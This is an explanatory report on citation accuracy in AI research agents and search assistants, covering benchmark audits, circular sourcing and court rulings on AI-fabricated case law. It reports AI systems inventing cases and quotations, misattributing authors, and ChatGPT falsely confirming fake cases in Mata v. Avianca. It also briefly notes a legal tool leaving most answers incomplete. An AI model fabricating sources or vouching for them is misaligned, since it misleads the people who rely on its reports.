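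The team put 303 questions to nine publicly available systems through their ordinary web pages. Of these, 168 were on contested issues, often with slanted wording, and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. In the results, which date from August 2025, citation accuracy was 79.1% for OpenAI's deep-research agent, 72.3% for You.com's, 62.1% for Microsoft Copilot's "Think Deeper" mode, 58.0% for Perplexity's agent, 50.3% for Google's and 39.3% for ARI, a second You.com agent. The abstract gives the range as 40% to 80%. GPT-5 with ordinary web search fell below that range, at 31.4%.

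Quick AI search engines, which answer in a paragraph or two, scored between 40% and 68%. Their thoroughness was only 20% to 24%, meaning they cited about a fifth of the supporting sources they could have. Venkit and colleagues found that these engines often cited an irrelevant source when another source they had listed would have supported the statement. A non-supporting citation therefore doesn't prove that the claim is false, or even that the tool lacked evidence for it.

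Some of the published numbers may contain errors. The table gives Google's agent a citation accuracy of 50.3%, while the text says 40.3%. For OpenAI's agent and for ARI, the share of relevant statements and the share of unsupported statements add up to exactly 100%. The two measures count different things, so this looks like a mistake. The table also says that 97.5% of the relevant statements from Perplexity's agent had no support in any listed source. That seems inconsistent with its citation accuracy of 58%, because every accurate citation marks a supported statement. Both figures can be right only if most of the accurate citations were on statements that the judge had classed as filler. Citation accuracy seems safer to use than the share of unsupported statements, although the accuracy figure for Google's agent remains uncertain.

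### Earlier scores for the same agents

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) had published citation scores for some of these agents a few months earlier in *DeepResearch Bench*. A model judge extracts each statement with the URL it cites and merges pairs that repeat the same fact from the same page. The judge then reads each cited page and decides whether the page gives sufficient evidence for the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of pairs that pass, and "effective citations" is the average number that pass per report. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* still uses both measures.

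Perplexity's agent had the highest accuracy of the four agents tested, at 90.2%, followed by Grok's at 83.6%, Google's at 81.4% and OpenAI's at 78.0%. Google's agent produced the most supported pairs per report, 111, compared with 41 for OpenAI's and 31 for Perplexity's. At these rates, each Google report would also contain about 25 unsupported pairs, compared with three or four in each Perplexity report.

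Du and colleagues also found that their automated scores agreed closely with the judgments of more than 70 human annotators. That comparison was of the reports' overall quality, so it doesn't show that the citation judge was right.

*ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to write a report on the topic of each of 100 published literature surveys. A model extracted each cited statement, looked for the closest passage on the cited page, and compared the two. In July 2025, 78.9% of cited statements from OpenAI's agent and 72.9% from Google's matched their source. A typical report from OpenAI's agent had 88 cited statements, of which about 19 failed the check. For Google's agent, about 26 of 96 failed.

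The team also ran the underlying models, giving each a search tool, a page reader and at most five tool calls. Citations from o3, the model inside OpenAI's agent, matched only 31.4% of the time, and those from Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 59.2% of the time. This seems to conflict with the search-depth experiment, because the agents search far more than five times and still cite more accurately. The companies probably build other steps into their agents, such as a separate writing stage, and these may matter more than the amount of searching. Li and colleagues suspect this too but can't inspect the products.

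They also had two Gemini models look up uncited statements online and vote on whether they were correct. According to these votes, 95.8% of uncited statements from OpenAI's agent were correct, and 92.2% from Google's. The two checks aren't equivalent, since a statement can be true without matching the page it cites, and uncited statements may be easier to get right. Still, the figures suggest that many of the mismatched citations were on true claims.

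Another benchmark, *DRACO* (2026), consists of 100 tasks drawn from Perplexity users' actual requests. Experts wrote a rubric for each task, and citation quality is one of the four things the rubrics grade. Perplexity's own agent came first overall, in every subject area and in every rubric category, including citation quality. The tasks may favour it because they come from people who had already chosen Perplexity for that kind of question. *DRACO* also reports citation quality as a rubric score, not as the share of supported pairs, so it can't settle whether 90% or 58% is the better figure for Perplexity.

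### What a non-supporting citation looks like

Li and colleagues give the example of a report by OpenAI's agent on software that turns plain questions into database queries. The report credited "Kulkarni et al. (2025)" with a training method that rewards a model when its query returns the right answer. The cited paper describes such a reward scheme, but Kulkarni is not one of its authors. Kulkarni had published a different paper on the same subject, which the report did not cite. Li and colleagues guess that Kulkarni's paper was in the model's training data and that the model merged the two. A reader who follows the link will find roughly the method described, and could easily repeat the wrong name.

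In a second example, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a system that counts bus passengers from video and linked to a page that does not exist. The audit records this fabricated citation as a mismatch because there is no text to compare with the statement. Rates of non-support can therefore include some fabricated citations.

Legal research offers the clearest cases, because a court decision has a definite outcome that a tool can get backwards when citing it. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three commercial tools in spring 2024: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. All three use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes an answer from documents the tool has fetched from a database. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and other vendors made similar promises.

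The researchers, based mainly at Stanford, wrote or collected 202 legal questions, registered them in advance and scored every answer by hand. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI gave misleading or false information in slightly over 17% of answers, and Westlaw's tool did so in 33%. All three did better than GPT-4 working without a database. The errors included these:

- Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court case *Robers v. United States* for the view that a lender who receives the collateral on a fraudulent loan has got part of the money back. The Court had held the opposite.
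- In a case about the online game Second Life, the same tool credited the court with recognising players' intellectual property. The court was only describing an announcement by the company that ran the game.
- It also claimed that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a decision of the United States Supreme Court on federal law, which a state court has no power to do. The Nebraska decision never mentions the other case.
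- Asked about notable opinions by a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI offered a real case that a different judge had decided.

All four answers cited real cases, so checking only that the cases existed would not have caught the errors. The advertising was close to true in the narrow sense that the links did lead to real legal documents. Magesh and colleagues argue that such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to notice. A lawyer can spot an invented case by searching for it, but has to read *Robers* to see that it doesn't support the claim.

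These figures aren't direct rates of non-supporting citations, because an answer counted as an error if it either contained a false statement or was "misgrounded", meaning correct but citing a source that did not support it or did not apply. The standard for what applies is also stricter than in the other audits, because a decision from the wrong jurisdiction fails even if it says what the answer claims.

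They also scored whole answers, which makes long answers look worse. Westlaw's averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. If answers made ten claims each, and every claim had an independent 4% chance of being wrong, about a third of the answers would contain at least one error, which is Westlaw's rate.

Declining to answer can lower a tool's error rate across all questions. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions, either refusing or leaving its main claims uncited. Almost half of its complete answers contained an error.

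These results are out of date. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test, and the models underneath such tools have changed several times since. The study's method is still useful because trained people read the cited decisions. A fourth reader, working only from the written rules, rescored 48 of the answers and agreed with the original scores 85% of the time. An automated score can hardly be more precise than this agreement between careful human readers.

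### Why audits of the same product disagree

Three of the audits tested agents from the same companies within a few months of each other in 2025.

| Agent | Du and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Venkit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 78.0% | 78.9% | 79.1% |
| Google | 81.4% | 72.9% | 50.3% |
| Perplexity | 90.2% | Not tested | 58.0% |

OpenAI's agent scored almost the same each time, even though the company moved from o3 to GPT-5 in between. Google's agent dropped 31 points between the first and last audits, and Perplexity's dropped 32. The questions changed between audits, and the products may have too. It also seems likely that the audits covered very different amounts of text.

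The scores from Du and colleagues imply about 137 pairs per report for Google's agent and 35 for Perplexity's. Venkit and colleagues counted about 24 statements per answer from Google's agent and 0.2 citations per statement, or about five citations per answer. Perplexity's agent gave about six. The scripts they used to collect answers from each company's web page may have missed most of the citations in these two products, or their questions, many of them on public controversies, may have produced much shorter reports. In either case, a score based on five citations per answer doesn't measure the same thing as one based on 137.

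The definition of a pair also matters. For example, a paragraph might have five sentences and one citation at the end, to a page that backs only the last two. Onweller and colleagues would count five pairs, two of which pass, for a score of 40%. Venkit and colleagues would record a single citation, on the last sentence, and score it 100%. The first four sentences would affect only their other measures, such as thoroughness. Many readers do take a citation at the end of a paragraph to cover the whole paragraph, which supports using the stricter rule. But that rule also penalises sentences that state the writer's own conclusions, which no source could be expected to contain.

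Partial support is harder to judge. A page may confirm that a drug lowered blood pressure but give a different figure, or confirm the figure for a different group of patients. Du and colleagues ask the judge for a yes or a no. In the audit by Venkit and colleagues, the judge may answer "full", "partial" or "none", but the support matrix records only yes or no, and the paper doesn't explain whether "partial" counts as a yes or a no.

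Studies differ in how they treat pages that don't open. Venkit and colleagues could not retrieve about 15% of the addresses, because of paywalls or missing pages, and left them out of the calculation. Li and colleagues counted at least one invented link as a mismatch. Leaving out dead links helps a product's score most when the product produces many of them, as Google's agent did in the audit by Rao and colleagues.

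These last two choices alone can change a score considerably. Suppose a report has 100 citations. Fifteen don't open, 50 lead to a page that fully supports the claim, 20 to a page that partly supports it, and 15 to a page that doesn't support it. An auditor who excludes the dead links and accepts partial support reports an accuracy of 70 ÷ 85, or 82%. One who counts the dead links as failures and requires full support reports 50%, even if both auditors judged each citation the same way.

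The studies also used different judges. Du and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Li and colleagues used GPT-4o, Venkit and colleagues used GPT-5 by default, and only the legal study relied on people throughout. Venkit and colleagues compared their judge with human annotators on 100 support decisions and found a correlation of 0.62, which they call moderate. Errors at that level could shift a score by several points in either direction, and the shift may differ between products if a judge is more accurate on some writing styles than others.

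The benchmarks differ substantially in terminology, scope and implementation, according to *DREAM* (2026), which sorts their measures into common categories. *DREAM* also separates whether a claim is true from whether its citation supports it, a distinction that headline figures for "accuracy" can easily blur.

The stricter way of counting is more informative for readers who want to use a report, because neither a dead link nor a page with a different figure confirms the figure in the report. By that standard, the higher scores in the table, including the steady 78% to 79% for OpenAI's agent, are probably somewhat inflated, because at least one of the audits behind them left out dead links.

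## How often are the sources weak or second-hand?

Three teams measured different kinds of weak sourcing, so there is no single rate. In the largest audit, 27% of citations were to a type of source that didn't suit the question. In a smaller one, a third of an assistant's answers cited several pages with the same origin. The third team classed 16% of the cited pages it could read as AI-written. These figures come from search assistants, so they are only a rough guide to deep-research agents. None of the teams counted how often a tool cites a second-hand account when it could have cited the original document.

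### Ten citations, one survey

The following case is invented. A company that sells scheduling software asks 200 of its customers how much time the product saves. It then announces in a press release that managers save six hours a week. A research agent writes "Automatic scheduling saves managers six hours a week" and cites ten pages:

- the press release
- a news agency's story, written from the press release
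- four newspapers that reprinted the agency's story
- a trade magazine's rewrite of the story
- an encyclopedia entry that cites the magazine
- a forum post that quotes the encyclopedia
- an AI-written guide to scheduling tools that took the number from one of the newspapers

All ten citations correctly pass the format, existence and support checks, because they are well formed, their pages are live, and every page gives the figure of six hours. Yet the only evidence for that figure is what 200 people told a company whose product they had chosen to keep. Nobody timed their work or asked the customers who had given up on the software. A reader might learn this from the press release, but not from the forum post. If the company had misprinted the number, all ten pages would repeat the error.

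This is circular sourcing, in which pages seem to confirm one another but draw on the same origin. *Arabic Financial NLP* (2026), on analysing financial texts by computer, discusses a similar case in which one explanation appears unchanged in ten news articles. Counting all ten shows how widely the explanation circulated, but it would be misleading as a count of independent explanations.

### How often citations share an origin

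Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, measured this directly. They grade an answer with a sequence of questions and stop at the first failure. They first check whether a central claim cites an existing, relevant page, then whether at least two cited pages support it, and then whether those pages go back to at least two independent origins, which they call "evidence roots". Later questions check whether the answer notices disagreement between sources and handles it well.

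The team graded 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant, all of which had already passed the service's own check of the final answer. Of these, 23 had no valid citation for the central claim, four lacked a second supporting source, and 85 (33.2%) failed the question on independence. A different 85 answers passed every question.

The assistant isn't always to blame for failing the independence question, because no honest answer can pass it if the search found only one origin. Another of the team's experiments suggests that teaching a model to attach citations doesn't solve this problem. The team trained a small model to write better-grounded answers from 512 fixed sets of search results, which the model couldn't add to. The number of answers that failed the first question fell from 186 to 20, but the number that failed on independence rose from 123 to 172.

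Many news articles on the web are copies of others. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy at another outlet. Some stories ran at 11 to 50 outlets. Most copies came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner or licensed content. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and many matching copies were missing from it. The method also relies on shared wording. When language models rewrote 200 articles, it linked none of the rewrites to the originals.

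Copies can also mislead a model judge. Metales and colleagues gave four models false claims about invented people, along with either one news report or several identical reprints from different outlets. The table shows how often each model accepted the claim as true.

| Model | One report | Three reprints | Ten reprints | Three reprints, with a note that they are one story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
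| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 44% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 0% |

The two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, treated reprints as confirmation even when given a note that they weren't. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note but overcorrected, also rejecting true claims that carried it. These models had to judge whether claims were true with almost no other evidence, which is harder than checking a claim against a page. Still, the results give reason to doubt that a model judge will notice, without help, when ten citations all repeat one source.

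Some benchmarks do score dependence on a single source. *Super Research* (2026), a test for research agents, penalises a report if one reference accounts for too large a share of its citations. That would catch a report that only summarises one document, but it would probably miss the scheduling example, where each of the ten pages is cited equally.

### Which sites the tools cite

In Rao and colleagues' audit of links, 18.2% of GPT-5.1's citations on the expert questions were to the discussion site Reddit, compared with under 1% for the other models. These addresses came from the search tool's results, so the figure may partly reflect what the search returned rather than what the model relied on.

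The broadest study is *Verified Misguidance* (2026), in which Seo, Jeong and colleagues put 11,200 questions from 28 specialist question-and-answer communities on Stack Exchange to ten models from five companies. The models could choose how many sources to cite and what kind. Among the 761,495 claim-citation pairs that the team could evaluate, 29.2% of the sources were blogs or social media, 21.1% were company pages, 17.5% were official institutions and 8.8% were research.

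The team chose communities where businesses have a stake in the answers, which probably raised the share of company pages. The measured share of blogs and social media is probably too low, because the team could read only 58% of the cited URLs and forums often blocked its crawler.

Other audits found quite different mixes. In *Synthetic Sources*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Wikipedia was the most cited site, with 3.6% of all citations, and PubMed Central, a US government archive of research papers, was second, with 3.3%. Government sites supplied a third of the citations among the 25 most cited sites, but that third includes PubMed Central, so much of it is research. The tools cited 59% of the sites only once, so a list of untrustworthy sites would do little to filter the sources.

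How often sources are second-hand also depends on the language and the type of question. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface* (2026) found that news media, industry portals and social media or independent creators accounted for about 69% of citations, while the tools rarely cited official sites directly. For questions about products, *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) found that 95.1% of ChatGPT's sources in one comparison were third-party pages and 4.9% were the brands' own sites. A third-party review is a second-hand source for a phone's battery capacity, but a better source than the manufacturer on the phone's quality.

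AI search doesn't seem to expose people to forums more than ordinary search, which many of them would otherwise use. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found that Reddit appeared for 42% of queries in Google's ordinary results but only 7% in Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of the page. Wikipedia appeared for 81% of queries in the ordinary results, 28% in AI Overviews and 49% in ChatGPT's search. A page of ordinary results lists many links, which raises all its figures.

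All these figures depend on how the researchers sorted the sites. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) left 60.1% of citations unclassified even after sorting the 200 most cited sites by hand. A domain name is also weak evidence of quality, since Reddit hosts both careful answers by specialists and jokes.

### Scoring a source against the question

Seo and colleagues score six types of source from 1 to 5 on how well they suit questions in each of ten subject areas. A personal blog might be suitable for a cooking question but not for a medical one. Ten specialists per subject independently rated the same combinations, and their ratings largely matched the scores. The study counts citations that score 1 or 2 as unsuitable, and 27.1% of all citations fell in that range.

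The type of source was the only failure in 19.8% of citations. In these cases, the page's purpose fitted the question and the sentence reflected the page well enough to pass the team's support score, so a support check would not catch the problem.

The models that chose better sources tended to report them less accurately. Only 8.0% of GPT-5's citations went to unsuitable sources, and 41.8% went to official institutions, but 42.3% misstated the page or were not supported by it. Claude Haiku misstated only 12.3%, but 30.1% of its sources were unsuitable. This may be partly because official documents are often long and technical, while a blog post may state exactly the claim the model is citing it for. Seo and colleagues attribute most of the difference to each company's search system, since models from the same company cited similar kinds of source.

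The share of unsuitable sources also rose with the number of citations, from 22.4% in answers with one to five citations to 31.7% in those with more than 20. Requiring many sources could plausibly have the same effect, but this comparison can't establish that, because models differ in both how many sources they usually cite and which search systems they use.

The share of unsuitable sources was nearly twice as high in medicine, law and finance as in other subjects, but the grid sets a higher standard for those three, so the same mix of pages would score worse there. The grid also scores pages by type rather than quality, so a doctor's careful blog post fails on a medical question while a badly run study passes.

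### Pages written by AI

Allaham and Diakopoulos ran the cited pages through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Of the 19,154 pages they could read, it classified 3,056 (16%) as AI-written. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

The detector made no mistakes on 200 texts by people and 200 by AI, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If it missed the same proportion of AI-written pages among those cited, their true share would be about 23%. The texts by people all dated from before ChatGPT, however, so the test doesn't show how the detector classifies pages that someone wrote and then polished with a chatbot.

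An AI-written source isn't always weak. Some of the flagged pages were on PubMed Central, where a paper can report a real experiment in a chatbot's prose. A tool citing another tool's answer is a clearer problem. The audit found 28 flagged pages from a site that describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool". Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT found to be sourcing data from AI-generated content* reports *The Guardian*'s finding that GPT-5.2 sometimes cited Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia, on less common topics such as Iranian politics.

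A small test shows how quickly circular sourcing can start. In January 2026 the blogger lilyraynyc, in *The AI Slop Loop*, published an AI-generated article about a Google search update that never happened. Within 24 hours, Google's AI Overviews presented the update as fact, although no other site had reported it. Other sites then covered the story, and the blogger deleted the article. A research agent searching then could have found several pages that seemed to confirm the update.

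### News answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC studied how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answer questions about the news. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed the answers in 14 languages, according to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers* reports a sample of 2,709 answers from the free versions.

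The often-quoted finding that 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems measures attribution errors, not how often sources were second-hand. MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* lists the problems as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions. The 31% would include an answer that credits a real BBC report with something it never said, but might exclude one that accurately credits a weak blog.

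Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* tested whether AI search tools can find an original article. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave eight tools an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and URL. They used only excerpts for which Google returned the original in its first three results. According to eWeek, more than 60% of the responses had incorrect or misleading citations, some of which pointed to syndicated or plagiarised copies. That figure also includes invented links and articles credited to the wrong publisher, so the share that pointed to copies must be smaller.

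### When a second-hand source is the better one

A rule allowing only primary sources would exclude useful review articles and forum threads. A good review article weighs dozens of studies and explains where they conflict, which can help a reader far more than one of the original papers. A forum thread may be the only public record of a software fault and its fix.

Such a rule is also easy to satisfy superficially. In the scheduling example, an agent could drop nine of the citations and keep the press release, which is the primary source for the company's claim. The report would then follow the rule but still rest on the same 200 replies. An agent could also find a paper through a review article, or read only its abstract, and cite it as if it had read the whole paper, much as a lawyer copied citations from another brief.

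Requiring two independent sources can also cause errors. In a simulation by Metales and colleagues, this rule rejected half of the true claims because they had only one independent source. It accepted 57% of the false claims that spread through ten copies of one report. The program that recognised copies missed each one 8% of the time, and a single miss was enough for the report to count as two independent sources. The chance of at least one miss among ten copies is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%.

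*DUET* (2026), on pairs of AI agents that solve and grade tasks, includes more flexible instructions. The agent should prefer primary sources and use a second-hand one only when it can't retrieve a primary one, in which case it must name the second-hand source and treat it as less certain. It may never cite a page it hasn't read. These rules allow for the review article and the forum thread. But the agent may also call a figure "corroborated" if it has read it on more than one page. The ten pages about the scheduling software would meet that condition.

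## What have court filings with invented case law shown?

Court rulings show that fabricated citations reach judges when nobody opens the cited cases, however many people or programs have handled the document. People who do open them often also find real cases in the same filing that don't support the argument. The rulings can't show how common either problem is, because even the largest collection, which had 2,184 entries in October 2026, contains only errors that a court noticed.

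### Why law is a good test

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions in a fixed form. In the United States, "908 F.3d 49" means page 49 of volume 908 of the Federal Reporter's third series, which prints decisions of the federal appeals courts. Because the citation identifies a single page, anyone with a legal database can check within a minute or so whether the case is there.

The fixed form of legal citations also makes them easy to fake. In The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who collects rulings on AI errors, argues that a model can follow the template without any case behind it. Since no lawyer knows every past case, he says, the only way to tell is to look the case up. A format check is close to useless because the invented citations are usually well formed.

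In a lawsuit, each side pays lawyers to find weaknesses in the other's brief (a written argument to the court), and an invented case is an obvious one. Few reports written for a company or a class are read by someone with a motive to find errors. Judges and their clerks also look up cases, and a judge can order a lawyer to explain under oath how an error got in. The resulting opinions describe how people checked their work, or failed to, in far more detail than an audit of finished reports can.

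The problem became widely known through *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawsuit by a passenger who said a metal serving cart had injured his knee. His lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Neither the airline's lawyers nor the judge could find the cases, and the judge ordered copies. The passenger's lawyers checked whether the cases were real by asking ChatGPT itself, and its answers wrongly confirmed that they were. The lawyers submitted what looked like the text of nearly all the cases. In June 2023 the judge fined them $5,000, largely because they had stood by the cases after he questioned them.

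### Three rounds of AI review

Two and a half years later, a lawyer named Steven Feldman lost his client's whole case in a similar way, as Judge Katherine Polk Failla describes in detail in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*. Feldman represented Affable, which was accused of trademark infringement. His June 2025 brief asking the court to dismiss the claim cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. Several of the real cases didn't contain the words he quoted from them.

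Joel MacMull, the lawyer for another defendant, noticed the errors within days and emailed Feldman a list of them. Feldman then asked MacMull to check the corrected draft. MacMull refused and eventually told the court.

At a hearing, Feldman testified that he found cases through Google and a research tool called vLex. He then ran some of the arguments through vLex again, put the brief through an AI citation checker called Paxton AI, and finally "ran [the brief] through AI to check again". He could have used Westlaw or Lexis, the two main commercial legal databases, at a bar association library, but said he hadn't had time to go. When Failla asked whether he had fully checked the citations himself before filing, he said he had not.

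The 14 invented cases are weaker evidence about the three AI checkers than a test would be, because the opinion doesn't establish what each program examined or whether Feldman asked any of them to confirm that the cases existed. Feldman claimed that the automated checks had introduced the errors. Failla didn't believe him, and concluded that AI had invented the cases and that he had never properly verified them. She also doubted much of the rest of his account.

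Her ruling didn't depend on the answer, because even by his own account Feldman had cited cases without reading them, which breaks the rules by itself. An appeals court had already held in *Park v. Kim* (2024) that lawyers must at least "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of" the decisions they rely on. A lawyer who confirmed that all 60 cases in a brief exist, but filed it without reading them, would still have broken that rule.

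When Feldman later replied to the judge's order to explain himself, he put words in quotation marks as if they came from the *Mata* ruling, but they came from a law firm's web article about it. He then submitted another brief that cited a "Himmelstein" case at 908 F.3d 49, a page that belongs to a criminal appeal. The case he meant was a 2021 New York decision, which other briefs in the lawsuit, including his own, had already cited correctly.

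He defended the citation with a screenshot of a Google Scholar search. The third result was a real case with a very similar name, but it had a different volume and page and concerned credit reports. Searching for a name will often turn up something that looks close enough, and a checker who wants the citation to be right may stop there.

On 5 February 2026 Failla entered default judgment against Affable, so the company lost without a ruling on whether the claims against it were sound. In October she ordered Feldman to pay MacMull $38,877.59 for his time and costs, according to the National Law Review (2026). Feldman had argued that MacMull's work was unnecessary. Failla answered that courts depend on lawyers to report other people's false citations. The award gives lawyers some reason to check each other's work, though a lawyer who checks a brief and finds no false citations presumably gets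 nothing.

### One admitted error, then fourteen more

Judge Thomas Cushing (2025) records in *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority* that a Chicago jury awarded $24 million in January 2025 to families who had sued the city's housing authority. The families said that lead exposure had made two children ill. The authority's law firm, Goldberg Segalla, challenged the verdict in a brief that cited 58 cases. The families' lawyers found that one of the most important cases did not exist.

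Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions* reports that the firm apologised and said an "exhaustive investigation" had traced the citation to one partner, who had used ChatGPT and not checked the result. The lead lawyer argued that this was a single citation out of 58.

The families' lawyers checked the citations and found fourteen places where the cited cases did not support what the firm had claimed. The judge described these as "non-existent quotes and fabricated holdings" (a holding is what a court decided), not fine differences of interpretation. The lawyers also found invented material in two earlier filings. If all fourteen were different cases in the same brief, about a quarter of its citations were bad, while the firm had admitted to fewer than 2%.

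Each lawyer at the firm could assume that someone else had looked up the cases. The partner who used ChatGPT knew that other partners would review her draft, and they did. The lead lawyer didn't think his final review included checking them. So several experienced people read the brief, and probably improved it, without checking that a case central to its argument existed.

Lawyers at Goldberg Segalla, including the partner who used ChatGPT, had published articles about the danger of using AI without checking its output. Feldman's false *Mata* quotation came from an article on the firm's site about the risks of ChatGPT in legal work.

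In December 2025 Cushing ordered the firm to pay $49,500 and the lawyer who signed the brief to pay $10,000, according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyer, law firm sanctioned for citing fake case in lead poisoning lawsuit*. The order required no payment from the partner who had used ChatGPT, whom the firm had already dismissed.

*An Illinois Court Responds to Hallucinated Cases*, a blog post by the law firm HeplerBroom, reports that the families' motion for sanctions over invented quotations also contained a false quotation, which came from asking ChatGPT for quotes about candour. If that is right, the lawyers missed an invented quotation despite having every reason to be careful.

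### What counts as fabricated

Courts usually call all these errors "hallucinations", but they differ on what counts as one. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, a New York case, Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein set out a narrow definition, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* quotes at length. He counted a citation as fabricated if nobody could find the case by name, or if the case wasn't at the cited location and had nothing to do with the point it was cited for.

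He left out typing errors, wrong page numbers and wrong names on otherwise correct citations. He also left out real cases on the right topic whose holding the lawyer had "completely mischaracterized", although he called such citations grossly misleading and said they might deserve sanctions too. His count therefore covers fabricated citations but omits many non-supporting ones.

In 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, counted more broadly than Gorenstein's definition would. It found over two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact in one lawyer's briefs. These included cases that did not exist, real cases that did not contain the quoted words, and real cases that did not support the point. The court left out typos and called its total conservative. If a brief had three invented cases and ten real ones whose holdings it got wrong, Gorenstein's definition would give three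 fabricated citations, while the Sixth Circuit's approach would give thirteen problems.

Courts now discipline lawyers for misrepresenting real cases as well as for citing invented ones. In November 2026 the Ohio Supreme Court suspended a lawyer indefinitely, as WVXU's *Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspends lawyer for citing fake cases* (2026) reports. She had cited four invented cases, misrepresented seven real ones, attached invented quotations to others, and made false statements when a judge asked where the cases came from. The head of the state bar association's grievance committee said he was struck by how hard the court came down on the misuse of real cases. The suspension also covered other misconduct, so it doesn't show what penalty the citations alone would have brought.

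A company called LawDistrict sorted 3,609 errors in these filings, according to Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026). Invented cases made up 53%, misrepresented real cases 26% and false quotations 20%. Audits of deep-research agents found the reverse, with non-supporting citations far more common than fabricated ones. The difference may arise because many people drafting court papers use an ordinary chatbot, perhaps without search. But misrepresented cases are also harder to catch than invented ones, which would produce the same pattern, so the 26% is probably too low.

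### Errors that the other side missed

*Dec v. Mullin* shows that opposing lawyers don't reliably catch fabricated citations, even though they have a motive to. The brief for the person appealing the denial of a visa waiver cited two non-existent cases and included a false quotation, and the lawyers on the other side didn't notice. In March 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, wrote that this "gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree" than the original error, as quoted in EDRM's *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations* (2026).

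They may have missed the false citations because nobody disputed the point they supported. The citations were in the section on the standard of review, the rule for how closely an appeals court examines the earlier decision, and Mondaq notes that both sides agreed on that rule. Opponents look up the cases that hurt them, so a false citation for something everybody accepts could go unnoticed indefinitely. The same is probably true of citations for background facts in a research report.

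The lawyer, a former chief immigration judge, denied using AI. She told the court that she had copied the passage from another brief but could not find that brief. *7th Circ. Scolds Ex-Judge For Citing Fake Cases In Brief* (Bott, 2026) reports that the judges found her denial plausible. If her account is true, she copied an invented citation from one document to another without using AI herself. In that case, she could have caught the error by looking up the two cases, but a ban on AI in her office would not have prevented it.

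In a Mississippi case, lawyers on both sides filed invented cases. Judge Sharion Aycock fined four of them $8,000 in total in June 2026 and barred two from her district for two years, according to The Straits Times. The Mississippi Free Press' *AI Hallucinations Prompt Mississippi Judge to Boot All Lawyers from Case* (2026) reports that one firm had been using in-house AI research software for about 90 days. Aycock also criticised local counsel who act as a "rubberstamp". Local counsel are lawyers admitted in a particular court who sign papers that a firm elsewhere has written.

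In June 2025, the High Court in London dealt with *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, in which 18 of the 45 citations in the claimant's papers were to cases that did not exist. The claimant had done the research himself with the help of AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. The judges found it extraordinary that a lawyer should depend on a client for legal research, rather than the other way round.

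### Asking the AI to fix its own errors

In *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers*, a Louisiana lawyer used the chatbot Claude to write a brief and gave it to a law clerk, who found invented quotations (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The lawyer listed the errors for Claude and asked for a corrected version. That version contained new fabrications, and he filed it without reviewing it.

Judge Jerry Edwards reviewed the motion himself and found seven quotations that were either missing from the decisions or misrepresented them. In May 2026 he fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, The Straits Times reports. The clerk's check of the first draft had worked, but the lawyer filed the second draft, in which any quotation could have been new.

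Using several AI tools hasn't reliably prevented these errors. Mondaq (2026) describes a Connecticut lawyer whose filing, drafted with three AI tools, contained four false quotations and four misrepresented holdings. In another Connecticut case, a person without a lawyer consulted four AI platforms and cited four fabricated cases. These examples don't show how often using several tools helps, because nobody records the filings in which a second tool caught the mistake. Legal research tools also make errors, and some appear in the rulings. In *Farris*, an appeal decided in April 2026, the lawyer had used Westlaw's CoCounsel.

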